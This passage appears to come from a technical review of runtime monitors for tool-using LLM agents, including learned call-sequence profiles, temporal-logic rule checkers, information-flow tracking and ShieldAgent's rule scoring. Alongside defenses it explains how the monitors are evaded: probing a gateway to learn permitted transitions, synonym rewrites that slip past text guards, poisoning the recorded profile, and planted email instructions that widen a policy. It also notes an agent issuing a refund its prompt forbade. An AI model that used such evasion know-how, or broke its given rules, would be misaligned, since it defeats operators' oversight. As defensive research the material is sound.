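Dang gives each rate a margin of error of at most 1.5 percentage points, which assumes that the 1,000 attempts are independent. Benchmark attacks are too similar to meet that assumption. According to *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, the attacks in Agent Security Bench follow fixed schemas in which only the payload varies. A thousand such attempts provide less information than a thousand attacks by people trying to get past this particular gateway.

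Praetor did worse where the agent's work was less predictable. Attack success was 8.6% for a travel planner with 32 tools and 12.6% for a research agent with 64, compared with an average of 5.6% over all five scenarios. Such agents follow many different paths, so their profiles allow more. Dang reports no results for Aegis in these two scenarios, so it is unclear whether Praetor would still have done better.

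### The 75% against 0% result

The widest gap in the paper is on a separate set of 200 payloads that place three normal calls before a harmful one. Without a firewall, 94% succeeded. Aegis let 75% through, and Praetor let none through in the structured scenarios (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.8%).

Dang built these payloads to show where per-call inspection fails, and says they are not an evaluation of Praetor. Each harmful call looks valid on its own, but the profile doesn't include the transition to it, so Praetor is bound to block it. The test is good evidence that such attacks exist and that a check like Aegis is vulnerable to them. It doesn't measure how often real attackers use such sequences, and 75% is not an estimate of how often Aegis would fail in real use.

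### Harmless tasks that fail

On the 100 held-out traces, Praetor blocked 12 calls, but only 2 tasks failed as a result. With so few traces, the confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from 0.2 to 7.0%. At 7.0%, a company with 1,000 tickets a day would have 70 failures. About two thirds of the blocked calls were part of rare sequences, and the others had arguments slightly outside the recorded bounds.

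When Dang increased the number of recorded traces from 500 to 5,000, the benign task failure rate fell to 0.2%, while attack success rose only slightly, to 2.6%. Dang recommends collecting several thousand traces before turning on strict blocking. For a new agent, that could mean the gateway monitors calls for a long time without blocking any.

Some of these rates, such as the 3.2% in the table above, cannot come from the 100 held-out traces, because a test with 100 tasks gives only whole percentages. A rate of 0.2% requires at least 500 tasks. Dang must have used more traces or averaged several runs, but does not say which. The small differences between these rates are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

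### Where the protection gives way

The profile restricts both the order of an attacker's calls and their arguments. To test how much each restriction contributes, Dang built 1,000 sequences by attaching data-theft steps to normal beginnings. Only 14 matched a path in the profile, and the argument checks stopped all 14. Because that sample is small, the 95% interval for the attack success rate among sequences that match a path extends to 23.2%.

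An attacker can learn most of the permitted call order by probing the gateway. In a simulation, an attacker who could try 100 calls at each state, and learn only whether the gateway allowed them, recovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including every high-value tool the agent had. The attacker then used the same kind of feedback to adjust harmful arguments and succeeded against 1.2% of 1,000 targets. Once an attacker has explored the profile, most of the protection comes from the guards.

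The guards for free text are the weakest of these. Removing them raised the success rate of tool poisoning from 3.0% to 18.5%. Even with them, 18% of 500 harmful texts passed after an automatic tool replaced words with synonyms. This follows from the design, because swapping in synonyms barely changes the text's embedding. Using a different embedding model reduced the share only to 16.5%.

Requiring an exact match for sensitive arguments cut the rate from 18% to 0.4%, but this assumes that the list of sensitive arguments is complete. The 18% rate still applies to any argument missing from the list. An agent that always reads the same few folders can work with a fixed list of paths, but a customer-service agent writes to new addresses every day, and requiring an exact match would block its messages to every new customer. Dang does not report how many harmless tasks fail when exact matches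 are required.

Another weakness is that if an attacker influences the agent while the builder is recording it, the profile will include the attack as normal behavior. Under the default settings, pruning keeps a transition pattern that occurs only a few times. A single recorded refund of $4,000 is also enough to raise the limit on that edge above $4,000, because the range depends on the extreme values.

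Dang assumes clean recordings and advises making them in an isolated test environment with prepared prompts. This keeps the profile clean but may miss things that real customers do. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded the normal behavior of Unix programs both by exercising their functions artificially and by tracing them in live use. Someone building an agent could start with artificial runs and add live ones after a person has reviewed them.

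Finally, an attacker may not need an unusual call. If the agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and pays a normal-sized refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, the trace fits the profile. Praetor can't detect this error because it has no access to the customer's request or the refund policy.

### Keeping the profile current

A profile describes the agent as it was during recording. Dang simulated an update by replacing a randomly chosen 20% of the agent's tools, and 24.0% of harmless tasks failed under the old profile.

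Praetor's remedy is for a person to review the blocked calls. Approved calls go into a queue, and the profiler adds them to the profile at its next scheduled run, for example overnight. After 350 approved sequences, the failure rate fell to 3.8%, still above the original 2.0%. Dang estimates that the review takes 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. That may be enough time to recognize a familiar workflow with a renamed tool, but it is hardly enough to investigate a doubtful one, and a hasty approval permits the sequence permanently. Letting the gateway learn new behavior by itself would save this work, but an attacker could then widen the profile by repeating a call.

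Changing the embedding model also makes the stored averages useless, so the builder must rebuild the profile. This takes about 12 seconds of computing with 500 traces.

All of these figures come from Dang, the sole author of the Praetor paper, which offers the code and traces for release "upon acceptance" or on request. Until others have run the system on their own agents, the results are best read as evidence that the approach can work for narrow, repetitive jobs, but they are too limited to predict a failure rate for a particular deployment.

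### Other models learned from traces

Praetor's automaton has no information about what the user asked for. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network that compares the task with the agent's sequence of steps. One part of the network turns the task into a list of numbers, and another part does this for the sequence. Training moves the two lists closer together when the task and sequence match and further apart when they don't, so a large distance suggests that the plan doesn't suit the task. The network also tries to reconstruct the sequence from a summary it has produced, and a poor reconstruction suggests a malformed plan.

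In a test with 1,000 normal traces and 836 altered ones, the network caught 91% of the altered traces, and 94% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 5% of the normal traces. GPT-5 made the altered traces by inserting one to three wrong steps, such as closing a music app in the middle of a search for songs. An attacker would choose less conspicuous steps. On two outside collections of failures and attacks, the network caught 86% and 92%, but neither collection contained normal traces, so false positives could not be measured there.

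The network took 32 milliseconds per trace on a GPU and 161 on a CPU. It became less accurate on long traces because it compresses every sequence into a fixed-size summary. It evaluates complete sequences of steps, so a gateway that ran it before each call would have to use it on unfinished ones, which Advani did not test.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) labels each step an agent takes with one of four letters, for exploring, executing, planning or verifying. In 347 traces from one agent system, tasks in which the agent planned, explored and planned again succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% overall. This was the only three-letter pattern with a statistically significant negative effect, and with 64 possible patterns, one such result could easily be chance.

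Deng uses the patterns to insert advice into the agent's prompt. Task success rose by 6.2 percentage points in a before-and-after comparison without random assignment. The method is designed to reduce wasted effort rather than stop attacks, and its action categories are too broad for a gateway. Sending an email and paying a refund are both labeled "execute", so a rule cannot specify which must come first.

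A profile can also record how often each transition occurs. Forrest and colleagues suggested this in 1996, using a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model for LLM agents. Its states are combinations of predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". The monitor uses the recorded frequencies to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. It can therefore act several steps before the harm, while Praetor reacts only to the current call.

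Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household agent, with 30 recorded runs for each task. Without the monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. When the monitor stopped the agent whenever predicted safety fell below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.60%, but completed tasks fell to 10.42%. Much of the safety at this threshold therefore came from preventing the agent from completing its tasks. At a 50% threshold, 21.35% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 41.14% of tasks. When the monitor warned the agent at the 90% threshold but let it continue, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of tasks.

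The probabilities are also rough estimates. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee on the household models would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Any such guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, so the predicates determine what history the monitor can take into account, much as the window does in Praetor. ProbGuard learns how the agent tends to behave, but an expert still has to choose the predicates and define which states are unsafe.

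## Writing sequence rules and enforcing them

A learned profile can show that a refund is usual but can't show whether it is proper. If the company already knows that the agent must verify a customer's identity before giving a refund, an engineer can write that rule down, and the gateway can enforce it from the first day without any recordings. But the engineer has to think of every rule that matters and state each one correctly.

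### From a sentence to a monitor

Suppose the customer-service agent also has a tool called `verify_identity`, and the rule is "no refund until the agent has verified the customer". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such statements about order. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G *p*: *p* holds at every step from now on.
- F *p*: *p* holds at some step, now or later.
- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
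- *p* U *q*: *q* holds at some step, and *p* holds at every step before it.
- *p* W *q*: the same, except that *q* may never happen, in which case *p* holds throughout.

The rule becomes ¬refund W verified, where ¬ means "not". Using U instead of W would also require verification to happen eventually, which a gateway can't ensure by blocking calls.

One way to compile the formula uses an equivalence, in which ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and":

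*p* W *q* = *q* ∨ (*p* ∧ X(*p* W *q*))

The formula holds if *q* holds now, or if *p* holds now and the formula holds again from the next step. For each possible event, the compiler fills in what is true of that event and simplifies the formula. A successful verification turns it into "true", because nothing remains to check. A refund before verification turns it into "false". Any other event gives back the original formula. Only these three formulas can arise, so the result is a security automaton with three states: unverified, verified and violated. The gateway blocks any call that would move the session into the violated state.

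Four calls show the automaton at work:

| Call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `read_ticket` | unverified | allow | unverified |
| 2. `issue_refund` | unverified | block | unverified |
| 3. `verify_identity`, which succeeds | unverified | allow | verified |
| 4. `issue_refund` | verified | allow | verified |

The second call leaves the state unchanged because the refund never happened. After the third, the gateway must wait for the tool's result before it changes state, because a call to `verify_identity` can fail. If the model puts the last two calls into one response, the gateway must hold or refuse the refund until the result arrives.

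Each check is a single table lookup. Compiling can take a lot of time and memory because the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case, but short rules like this one need only a few states. A builder with ten rules can run ten small automata side by side and block a call if it would move any of them into its violated state.

### Tying the rule to one customer

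The automaton above doesn't track which customer was verified, so once the agent has verified customer A, a refund to customer B also goes through. The rule needs a variable: for every customer *c*, ¬refund(*c*) W verified(*c*). The gateway then runs one copy of the automaton per customer or, more simply, keeps a set of verified customers. After the agent verifies A, the set is {A}, so the gateway allows a refund to A and blocks one to B.

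The gateway must also check that the refund is for the verified customer's own order. If `issue_refund` takes an order number, the gateway must look up the order's owner in the company's database. It must take the customer's identity from the verification tool's output, not from anything the model wrote, because the model could name the wrong person if it is manipulated or makes a mistake.

### AgentSpec

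*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules that a monitor enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers a check on whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the monitor asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prescribed action or make the model reconsider its plan.

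The refund rule would use `issue_refund` as its trigger, "this customer is unverified" as its check and "stop" as its enforcement action. The check is a Python function that receives the user's request and the steps so far. AgentSpec has no operator for "until" or "before", so the developer has to write the code that searches those steps for a successful verification. This allows almost any rule, but developers must implement the ordering themselves and can introduce bugs.

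To test AgentSpec on a coding agent, Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky code and gave the agent 30 risky instructions of each kind. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% matches these results only if one excludes two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. One reason to exclude them is that the agent's code in those categories did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it provides no false positive rate for normal work.

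Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out between 0 and 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, while its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight traffic scenarios, the rules kept a self-driving car within the law in every run. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average for the coding agent and the robot. Most of the rules in the paper concern the current action and its surroundings, such as pouring water onto a laptop, so these results are weak evidence of how well rules that span many calls would work.

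### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can use and with which arguments, rather than the order of calls. Each rule specifies a tool, an effect (allow or forbid) and conditions on the arguments. Forbidding rules take precedence over allowing ones, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. With a fixed policy, Progent would judge each call on its own, but the policy can change after each call, so earlier calls can affect which later ones are allowed.

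In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the policy-writing model follows this instruction, it will next propose adding `send_email`.

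Progent checks each policy update proposed during a run with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions on numbers, text and other values can all hold at once. The solver looks for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update counts as an expansion, even if it also removes some permissions, and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. A company can also set fixed rules that no update overrides.

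This design handles sequence rules that remove permissions more easily than rules that add them. "No email after reading a confidential file" only removes a permission, so Progent can apply it automatically if the language model proposes the change. "No refund until the agent has verified the customer" adds a permission after the verification, so someone has to approve the change or authorize it in advance. An automaton can enforce both rules without anyone's approval.

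On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which Dang also used, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of normal tools.

In these runs, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The results therefore measure the quality of the model's policies, not the benefit of the solver's check. Even with the first policy fixed for the whole run, attack success on AgentDojo was only 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success was zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so reviewing them may be manageable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations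 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own policy. The solver's check guards against this only if the approver refuses the expansion.

### Agent-C

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, has a rule language in which order is explicit. Its main forms are:

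- **Before:** if the agent calls one tool, it must have called another earlier.
- **After:** if the agent calls one tool, it must call another later.
- **Seq:** the agent must call two tools in the given order.
- **Forall** and **Exists:** a condition must hold for every call to a tool, or for at least one.

The conditions can refer to arguments, to the results of earlier calls and to current data in the tools' own systems.

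In one Agent-C example from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, a customer asked to return a camera. The agent's only guard was DynaGuard, a language model that judges actions against a written policy. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking. The Agent-C rule allows `get_order_details` only if an earlier `find_user_id_by_email` call found a user and the order belongs to that user. This ties the rule to one customer, as the refund rule requires.

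To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logic, and uses an SMT solver to determine whether any continuation would satisfy all the rules. It discards the call if the solver finds no such continuation or reaches no answer. Agent-C therefore blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable, such as opening a file when one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and another forbids closing files. But the agent may not follow a continuation that satisfies the rules. If it tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can only end the session with an error, and its proof that whole sessions comply covers only those that end normally.

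Agent-C enforces its rules while the model is writing the call. With an open-weight model, it can discard part of a call, such as one argument, and have the model generate that part again. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, the agent receives an error message.

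Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Conformance measures how well the agent keeps to the policy, and utility is the share of tasks it completes without breaking the policy. The results for open-weight models were:

| Measure | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, average of all open-weight models and tasks | 37.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 100% |
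| Utility, Qwen3-32B on retail tasks | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |

The gains were smaller for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and its utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its utility from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Utility is a more informative measure than compliance with the formal rules, because a check that rejects every violation of those rules will score 100% on compliance. Utility rose because many agents found a permitted way to finish the task after a refusal. Agent-C also prevented all harm in 17 adversarial tasks per domain, while some of the other setups caused harm in over 20% of the retail tasks. In one retail task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard attempted the refund, even though its prompt included the rule against it.

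Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a check. If a second agent refunds the same order between the check and the call, the verdict is based on outdated information.

### Rules about where data came from

A gateway can miss a leak even if it has a complete list of the tools the agent called. Suppose that in two sessions the agent calls `read_ticket`, `read_file`, `write_summary` and `send_email` in that order, and emails the same customer. The file contains the public returns policy in the first session and internal notes on suspected fraud in the second, where the summary paraphrases them. Checking the tool sequence and the recipient can't distinguish the two sessions, and searching the email for confidential phrases may miss the paraphrase. The gateway has to track where the email's content came from.

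Fides, which Dang compared with Praetor, does this by labeling data for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a trusted source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes how Fides updates these labels as the agent works and hides some information from the model. Text that the model has not read can't influence its next call, so the gateway doesn't have to treat that call as tainted. Shi and colleagues point out that someone has to label the data sources in advance.

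*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and draws an edge wherever one event may depend on another. Its policies are in Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. In ordinary Datalog notation, a rule against the leak could look like this:

```
tainted(X) :- confidential(X).
tainted(Y) :- tainted(X), edge(X, Y).
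deny(E)    :- email(E), external(E), tainted(E).
```

The first line marks the confidential file. The second passes the mark along every edge, so it reaches the summary and then the email, no matter how many steps are in between. The third denies any external email that carries the mark. FORGE releases an action only if the policy derives a permission for it and no denial.

The verdict is only as accurate as the dependency edges it is based on. Linking everything the model has read to everything it writes afterwards makes the check as restrictive as cautious labeling, and omitting a real dependency lets the leak through.

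When a value must arrive unchanged, a simpler check is enough. The gateway can require the account number in a refund to equal the one the customer database returned. A number planted in a ticket then fails the check, even though the sequence of tool names again looks normal.

### Temporal policies at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells sequence rules as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The service's gateway policies became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). These policies are written in Cedar, a language that evaluates each request on its own and can't describe a sequence (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026, AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) introduced temporal policies, written in a new open-source language called Dogwood.

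AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains the reason for the addition. In conventional software, the program's own code ensures that actions happen in the right order, so access control can treat each one separately. An agent chooses its tools, their arguments and the order of its calls while it runs. It might look up a customer, invent a different account number and transfer money there, or get stuck in a loop and place dozens of trades. Each of these calls could pass a stateless check.

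The policy engine records each session's events and checks its rules against that record. A rule can require that an event occurred within a time window, that a condition has held since some event, or that a count or sum stays within a limit. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies* documentation, an agent may sell shares only if the approval tool approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour.

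AWS's longer example is a hypothetical private bank, so it illustrates the rules but doesn't test them. The bank's agent must retrieve the client's profile and then load the portfolio before rebalancing it. Trades in one session may not exceed $60,000 in total. Any trade over $25,000 needs the advisor's approval, and each approval covers one trade, which the policy enforces by requiring that no trade has gone through since the approval. As printed, however, the policy doesn't tie the approval to an amount or a stock, so approval for a $26,000 trade would also satisfy this rule for a $5 million trade. The share-selling rule in the documentation avoids this gap.

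The spending cap applies only within a session. The caller supplies the session identifier, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so the application has to assign identifiers in a way the agent can't influence. Rules can look back at most 24 hours. Adding or changing a temporal policy also resets every running total, because it ends the open sessions and their replacements start with an empty history.

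### When the rule itself is wrong

A monitor that works perfectly will enforce a mistaken rule just as faithfully as a correct one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that runtime guarantees depend on the correctness of the policy. The rules printed in AWS's post show how easily mistakes happen:

- The $60,000 cap adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of the cost of trades.
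- A rule meant to stop trading 15 minutes after the advisor's last interaction permits trades *unless* the advisor has interacted in that time, which is the reverse.
- A rule meant to compare the portfolio number with the client's profile never checks the portfolio number.

The rules also fail in combination. Each is a permission, and AgentCore allows a request if one permission applies and no prohibition overrides it. With all seven rules loaded as printed, a recent price quote alone would permit a trade of any size. The conditions would have to be written as prohibitions to work as restrictions.

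The examples in the Agent-C paper have similar gaps. The store's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and ZIP code, but the printed rule accepts only the email lookup and would block customers who use the other method. The policy allows refunds to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the printed condition accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its identifier. The rules used in the tests may be more complete, but specialists in rule languages made these errors in short examples, and a company's full policy is much longer.

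Missing rules are as much of a problem as wrong ones, and the systems handle them differently:

| System | How a rule can use history | A call that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The developer's own code reads the earlier steps | Runs |
| Progent | The policy changes between calls | Gateway blocks it |
| Agent-C | Operators such as Before refer to the trace | Runs |
| AgentCore | Operators refer to the session's recorded events | Gateway blocks it |

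If the gateway allows calls that no rule covers, a new tool is unrestricted by default, and nobody may notice until it does harm. Blocking those calls makes tasks fail when a rule is missing, which loses some work but makes the omission easier to find.

To reduce the work of writing rules, several designers have a language model draft them. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, the rules caught 87% of risky code in new cases and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios. For the household robot, 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, recognizing only the sensitive files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can translate policies into Agent-C rules, and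 AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar service. A person still has to check whether the formal rule matches the intended one. AgentCore's log-only mode helps by showing what a rule would have allowed or blocked before it is enforced.

Designers also reply that a few rules can cover many cases. The 25 AgentSpec rules for code covered 750 risky instructions, and a single rule about pouring prevented 96 household hazards. However, the researchers wrote these rules for the benchmarks' own risk categories, and real incidents are not categorized in advance.

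*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) helps identify where rules are worth the effort. It examines cases in which an agent breaks the policy, the tool makes the forbidden change, and no error appears in the trace. The remedy is a gate that runs before each call that would change data and checks the call against conditions a program can decide from the current records. In one benchmark domain, these gates recovered a measurable share of the failed tasks. They added little where the tools already checked their own preconditions. Blocking a wrong call also did not always help, because the agent sometimes failed to find the right one.

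The paper doesn't claim that gates improve agents in general, since its evidence comes from a single successful domain. It does suggest a sensible order of work, starting with the tools that change data and don't reject forbidden requests. If `issue_refund` already rejects a refund larger than the order, repeating that rule in the gateway gains little, but a tool that pays any amount the agent requests needs the rule urgently.

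## Turning policy documents into checkable rules: ShieldAgent

Many companies already have policies that their agents ought to follow, but these are long documents written for people. ShieldAgent is a shield model that converts such documents into logical rules and checks another agent's actions against them. In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) present it mainly as a guard for web agents, which click and type in a browser, but say it can protect other agents too. ShieldAgent builds the rules offline, once for each policy, and then checks each proposed action at runtime.

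### One sentence from GitLab's handbook

GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, publishes a handbook of company policies. One sentence in it forbids users from accessing, modifying, deleting or distributing GitLab's or its users' confidential information without authorization. Chen and colleagues include the rule that ShieldAgent derived from this sentence in their paper, so it can illustrate every step.

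In the first step, GPT-4o reads the document section by section and records each policy as a separate entry with four fields: definitions of terms, scope, the policy's text and a reference to its source. The model is instructed to copy the text exactly and to leave a definition or scope empty if it is unclear. For the GitLab sentence, the scope is all data handled through GitLab's services, and the source is the acceptable use policy.

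The definition field is already wrong, because it defines "confidential information" as unauthorized access to protected data, or its modification or dissemination. That describes a breach, so it doesn't help anyone decide which data is confidential.

Next, GPT-4o translates the entry into predicates and a rule in LTL, the notation for rules about order. An action predicate names what the agent is about to do, here `delete_data`. State predicates describe the circumstances, here `is_confidential_data` and `user_authorized`. With → for "implies", the rule is:

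(is_confidential_data ∧ ¬user_authorized) → ¬delete_data

This rule covers only one of the sentence's four verbs, so accessing, modifying and disseminating data need separate rules. The printed rule also calls its second predicate `is_authorized_user`, which is clearly the same predicate as `user_authorized` in the list above it. A program that matches predicates by name would have no value for `is_authorized_user`, because no step provides one.

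None of the three rules in the paper's case studies contains a temporal operator such as "until". They put any condition that depends on the past, such as whether someone granted authorization earlier, inside a predicate.

ShieldAgent also extracts "physical rules", which relate state predicates to each other. For example, GitLab classifies private data as "red data", which gives the rule is_private → is_red_data.

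### Refining and merging the rules

A rule is useful only if its predicates can be checked. For example, the predicate "the user is authorized" doesn't specify who must authorize what, or how the guard would find out. ShieldAgent therefore has GPT-4o review the rules and rewrite any predicate that is vague or inaccurate, or that combines several facts.

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later guard similar to ShieldAgent, gives an example of a good rewrite of a policy rule. The original rule protects "critical" system files, and the guard wrongly treats a temporary log file as critical. A human expert then changes the rule to depend on which folder the file is in, which a program can check.

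When the budget is limited, ShieldAgent has GPT-4o review the rules that seem vaguest first. It estimates a predicate's vagueness by embedding its description and averaging its similarity to the *k* most similar predicates of the same type. Each rule gets the score of its vaguest predicate. This method assumes that concrete rules use distinctive terms, so it is only a rough guide. For example, "the refund exceeds $500" and "the refund exceeds $5,000" are both precise, but they would score as vague because they resemble each other. The score affects only the order of review, so a bad estimate matters mainly when the budget runs out.

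ShieldAgent then groups similar predicates and asks GPT-4o to merge duplicates, such as `user_authorized` and `is_authorized_user`. GPT-4o can also wrongly merge predicates with different meanings. If it merges "may view the data" with "may delete the data", a user with permission to view the data would also have permission to delete it. The prompt requires the merged rules to keep the original meaning, but GPT-4o again judges whether they do.

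ShieldAgent alternates between refining and merging until nothing changes or the budget runs out. Human experts can correct the result, but this is optional.

### Grouping rules by action

Checking every rule before every action would be slow, so ShieldAgent prepares a circuit for each action, containing the relevant rules and their weights. It first groups state predicates that occur in the same rule or have similar meanings, then adds the rules that use them to each group. If any rule in a group mentions `delete_data`, the circuit for `delete_data` includes every rule in that group. The GitLab rule is therefore in the same circuit as other rules about confidential data, including some about sharing it.

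The printed algorithm merges two groups whenever a rule uses predicates from both. A general predicate such as `user_authorized` appears in rules about many actions, so it could cause their groups to merge until one circuit contains most of the policy. This would slow the check but not change its verdicts, because rules about other actions don't affect the score explained below.

The last offline step is to learn a weight for each rule. It uses the same score.

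### Checking an action

Suppose an agent working on GitLab is about to delete a file of customer records. The runtime stage handles the deletion as follows:

| Step | In the example | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the action | A click on a button means `delete_data` | Interpretation of the agent's output |
| Retrieve the circuit | The rules for `delete_data` | A lookup |
| Plan the checks | Find out what the file contains and who authorized the deletion | A language model, guided by similar checks that worked before |
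| Fill in the predicates | Confidential: true. Authorized: false | Two small trained models, plus moderation services that classify content |
| Verify each rule | The GitLab rule is violated | Code that a language model writes and a computer runs |
| Score the action | The score is below the threshold, so the action is unsafe | A formula |
| Explain the verdict | The user had no authorization | A language model |

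The lookup, code execution and formula are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. But language models produce their input, so the check can be wrong even if its logic is perfect. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) therefore groups ShieldAgent with guards that can reduce violations but can't rule them out.

For the two small models, Chen and colleagues trained versions of InternVL2-2B, an open model that reads text and images. One searches the history and lists what it finds, and the other answers yes-or-no questions.

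ShieldAgent is stateful because it keeps the session's earlier observations and actions and searches them for evidence whenever a predicate requires it. Its answer therefore depends on a model finding the right passage. To enforce the $1,000 cap on refunds, it would have to find all earlier refunds and add them up, and if the search missed one, the total would be too low.

Searching the history can also make old evidence count twice. If the user confirmed one deletion, a search for "the user has confirmed" before the next deletion will find the same message, so the predicate has to specify which deletion the user confirmed. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into gates that need no language model at runtime. These gates avoid the problem by accepting each confirmation for only one change.

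### Scoring the action

ShieldAgent doesn't automatically block an action that violates a rule. It weighs the rules in the circuit against each other using a Markov logic network, a model that assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false predicates. Such a combination is called a world. If rule *r* has weight θ*ᵣ*, then

P(world) = (1/Z) · exp(sum of θ*ᵣ* over the rules that hold in that world)

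where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

ShieldAgent compares the world in which the agent takes the action with the world in which it doesn't, and keeps all state predicates the same. It allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

Chen and colleagues call this the relative safety condition. They use a difference because the probability of a single world is unstable, and comparing it directly with a threshold could cause many false alarms.

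The difference has a simple form. Let S₁ be the summed weight of the rules that hold if the agent acts, and S₀ the summed weight of those that hold if it doesn't. With the state predicates fixed, only these two worlds are possible, so

P(action) = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₀) and P(no action) = e^S₀ / (e^S₁ + e^S₀)

Subtracting one from the other gives

score = (e^S₁ − e^S₀) / (e^S₁ + e^S₀) = tanh((S₁ − S₀)/2)

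The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1 and keeps its sign.

Take an agent that is about to delete data with permission but without confirmation, and a circuit with two rules:

| Rule | Weight | Holds if the agent deletes | Holds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only if confirmed | 2 | no | yes |
| Delete only if permitted | 1 | yes | yes |
| Summed weight of rules that hold | | S₁ = 1 | S₀ = 3 |

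The score is tanh((1 − 3)/2) = tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76. The second rule adds 1 to both sums, which cancels out, so only the violated rule affects the score.

### Why the threshold must not be positive

Both rules in the example are prohibitions that an agent can't break without deleting something, so they always hold in the world without the action. If a circuit contains only such rules, and no weight is negative, S₀ is the total of all the weights and S₁ can't exceed it. The score is therefore at most 0, and it reaches 0 only when the action violates no rule with a positive weight.

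Chen and colleagues advise raising ε where safety is more critical, but with forbidding rules this works only up to zero, because a positive threshold would make the guard block everything. At zero, any violation of a rule with positive weight blocks the action, so the size of the weights matters only if the threshold is negative. At ε = −0.5, an action may violate rules with a total weight of up to about 1.1. At ε = −0.8, the unconfirmed deletion above would go ahead.

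The three rules in the paper's case studies all have this forbidding form. The prompt for translating policies into LTL does not. To illustrate the policy that only authorized users can access personal data, it offers this formula:

(is_authorized ∧ has_legitimate_need) → access_personal_data

Read literally, this means that anyone with authorization and a legitimate need must access the data. If such a user doesn't, the rule fails, so accessing the data gets a positive score, which is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46 with a weight of 1. For a user who lacks either authorization or a legitimate need, the rule holds whether or not they access the data, so the score is 0 and a threshold of zero lets the access through.

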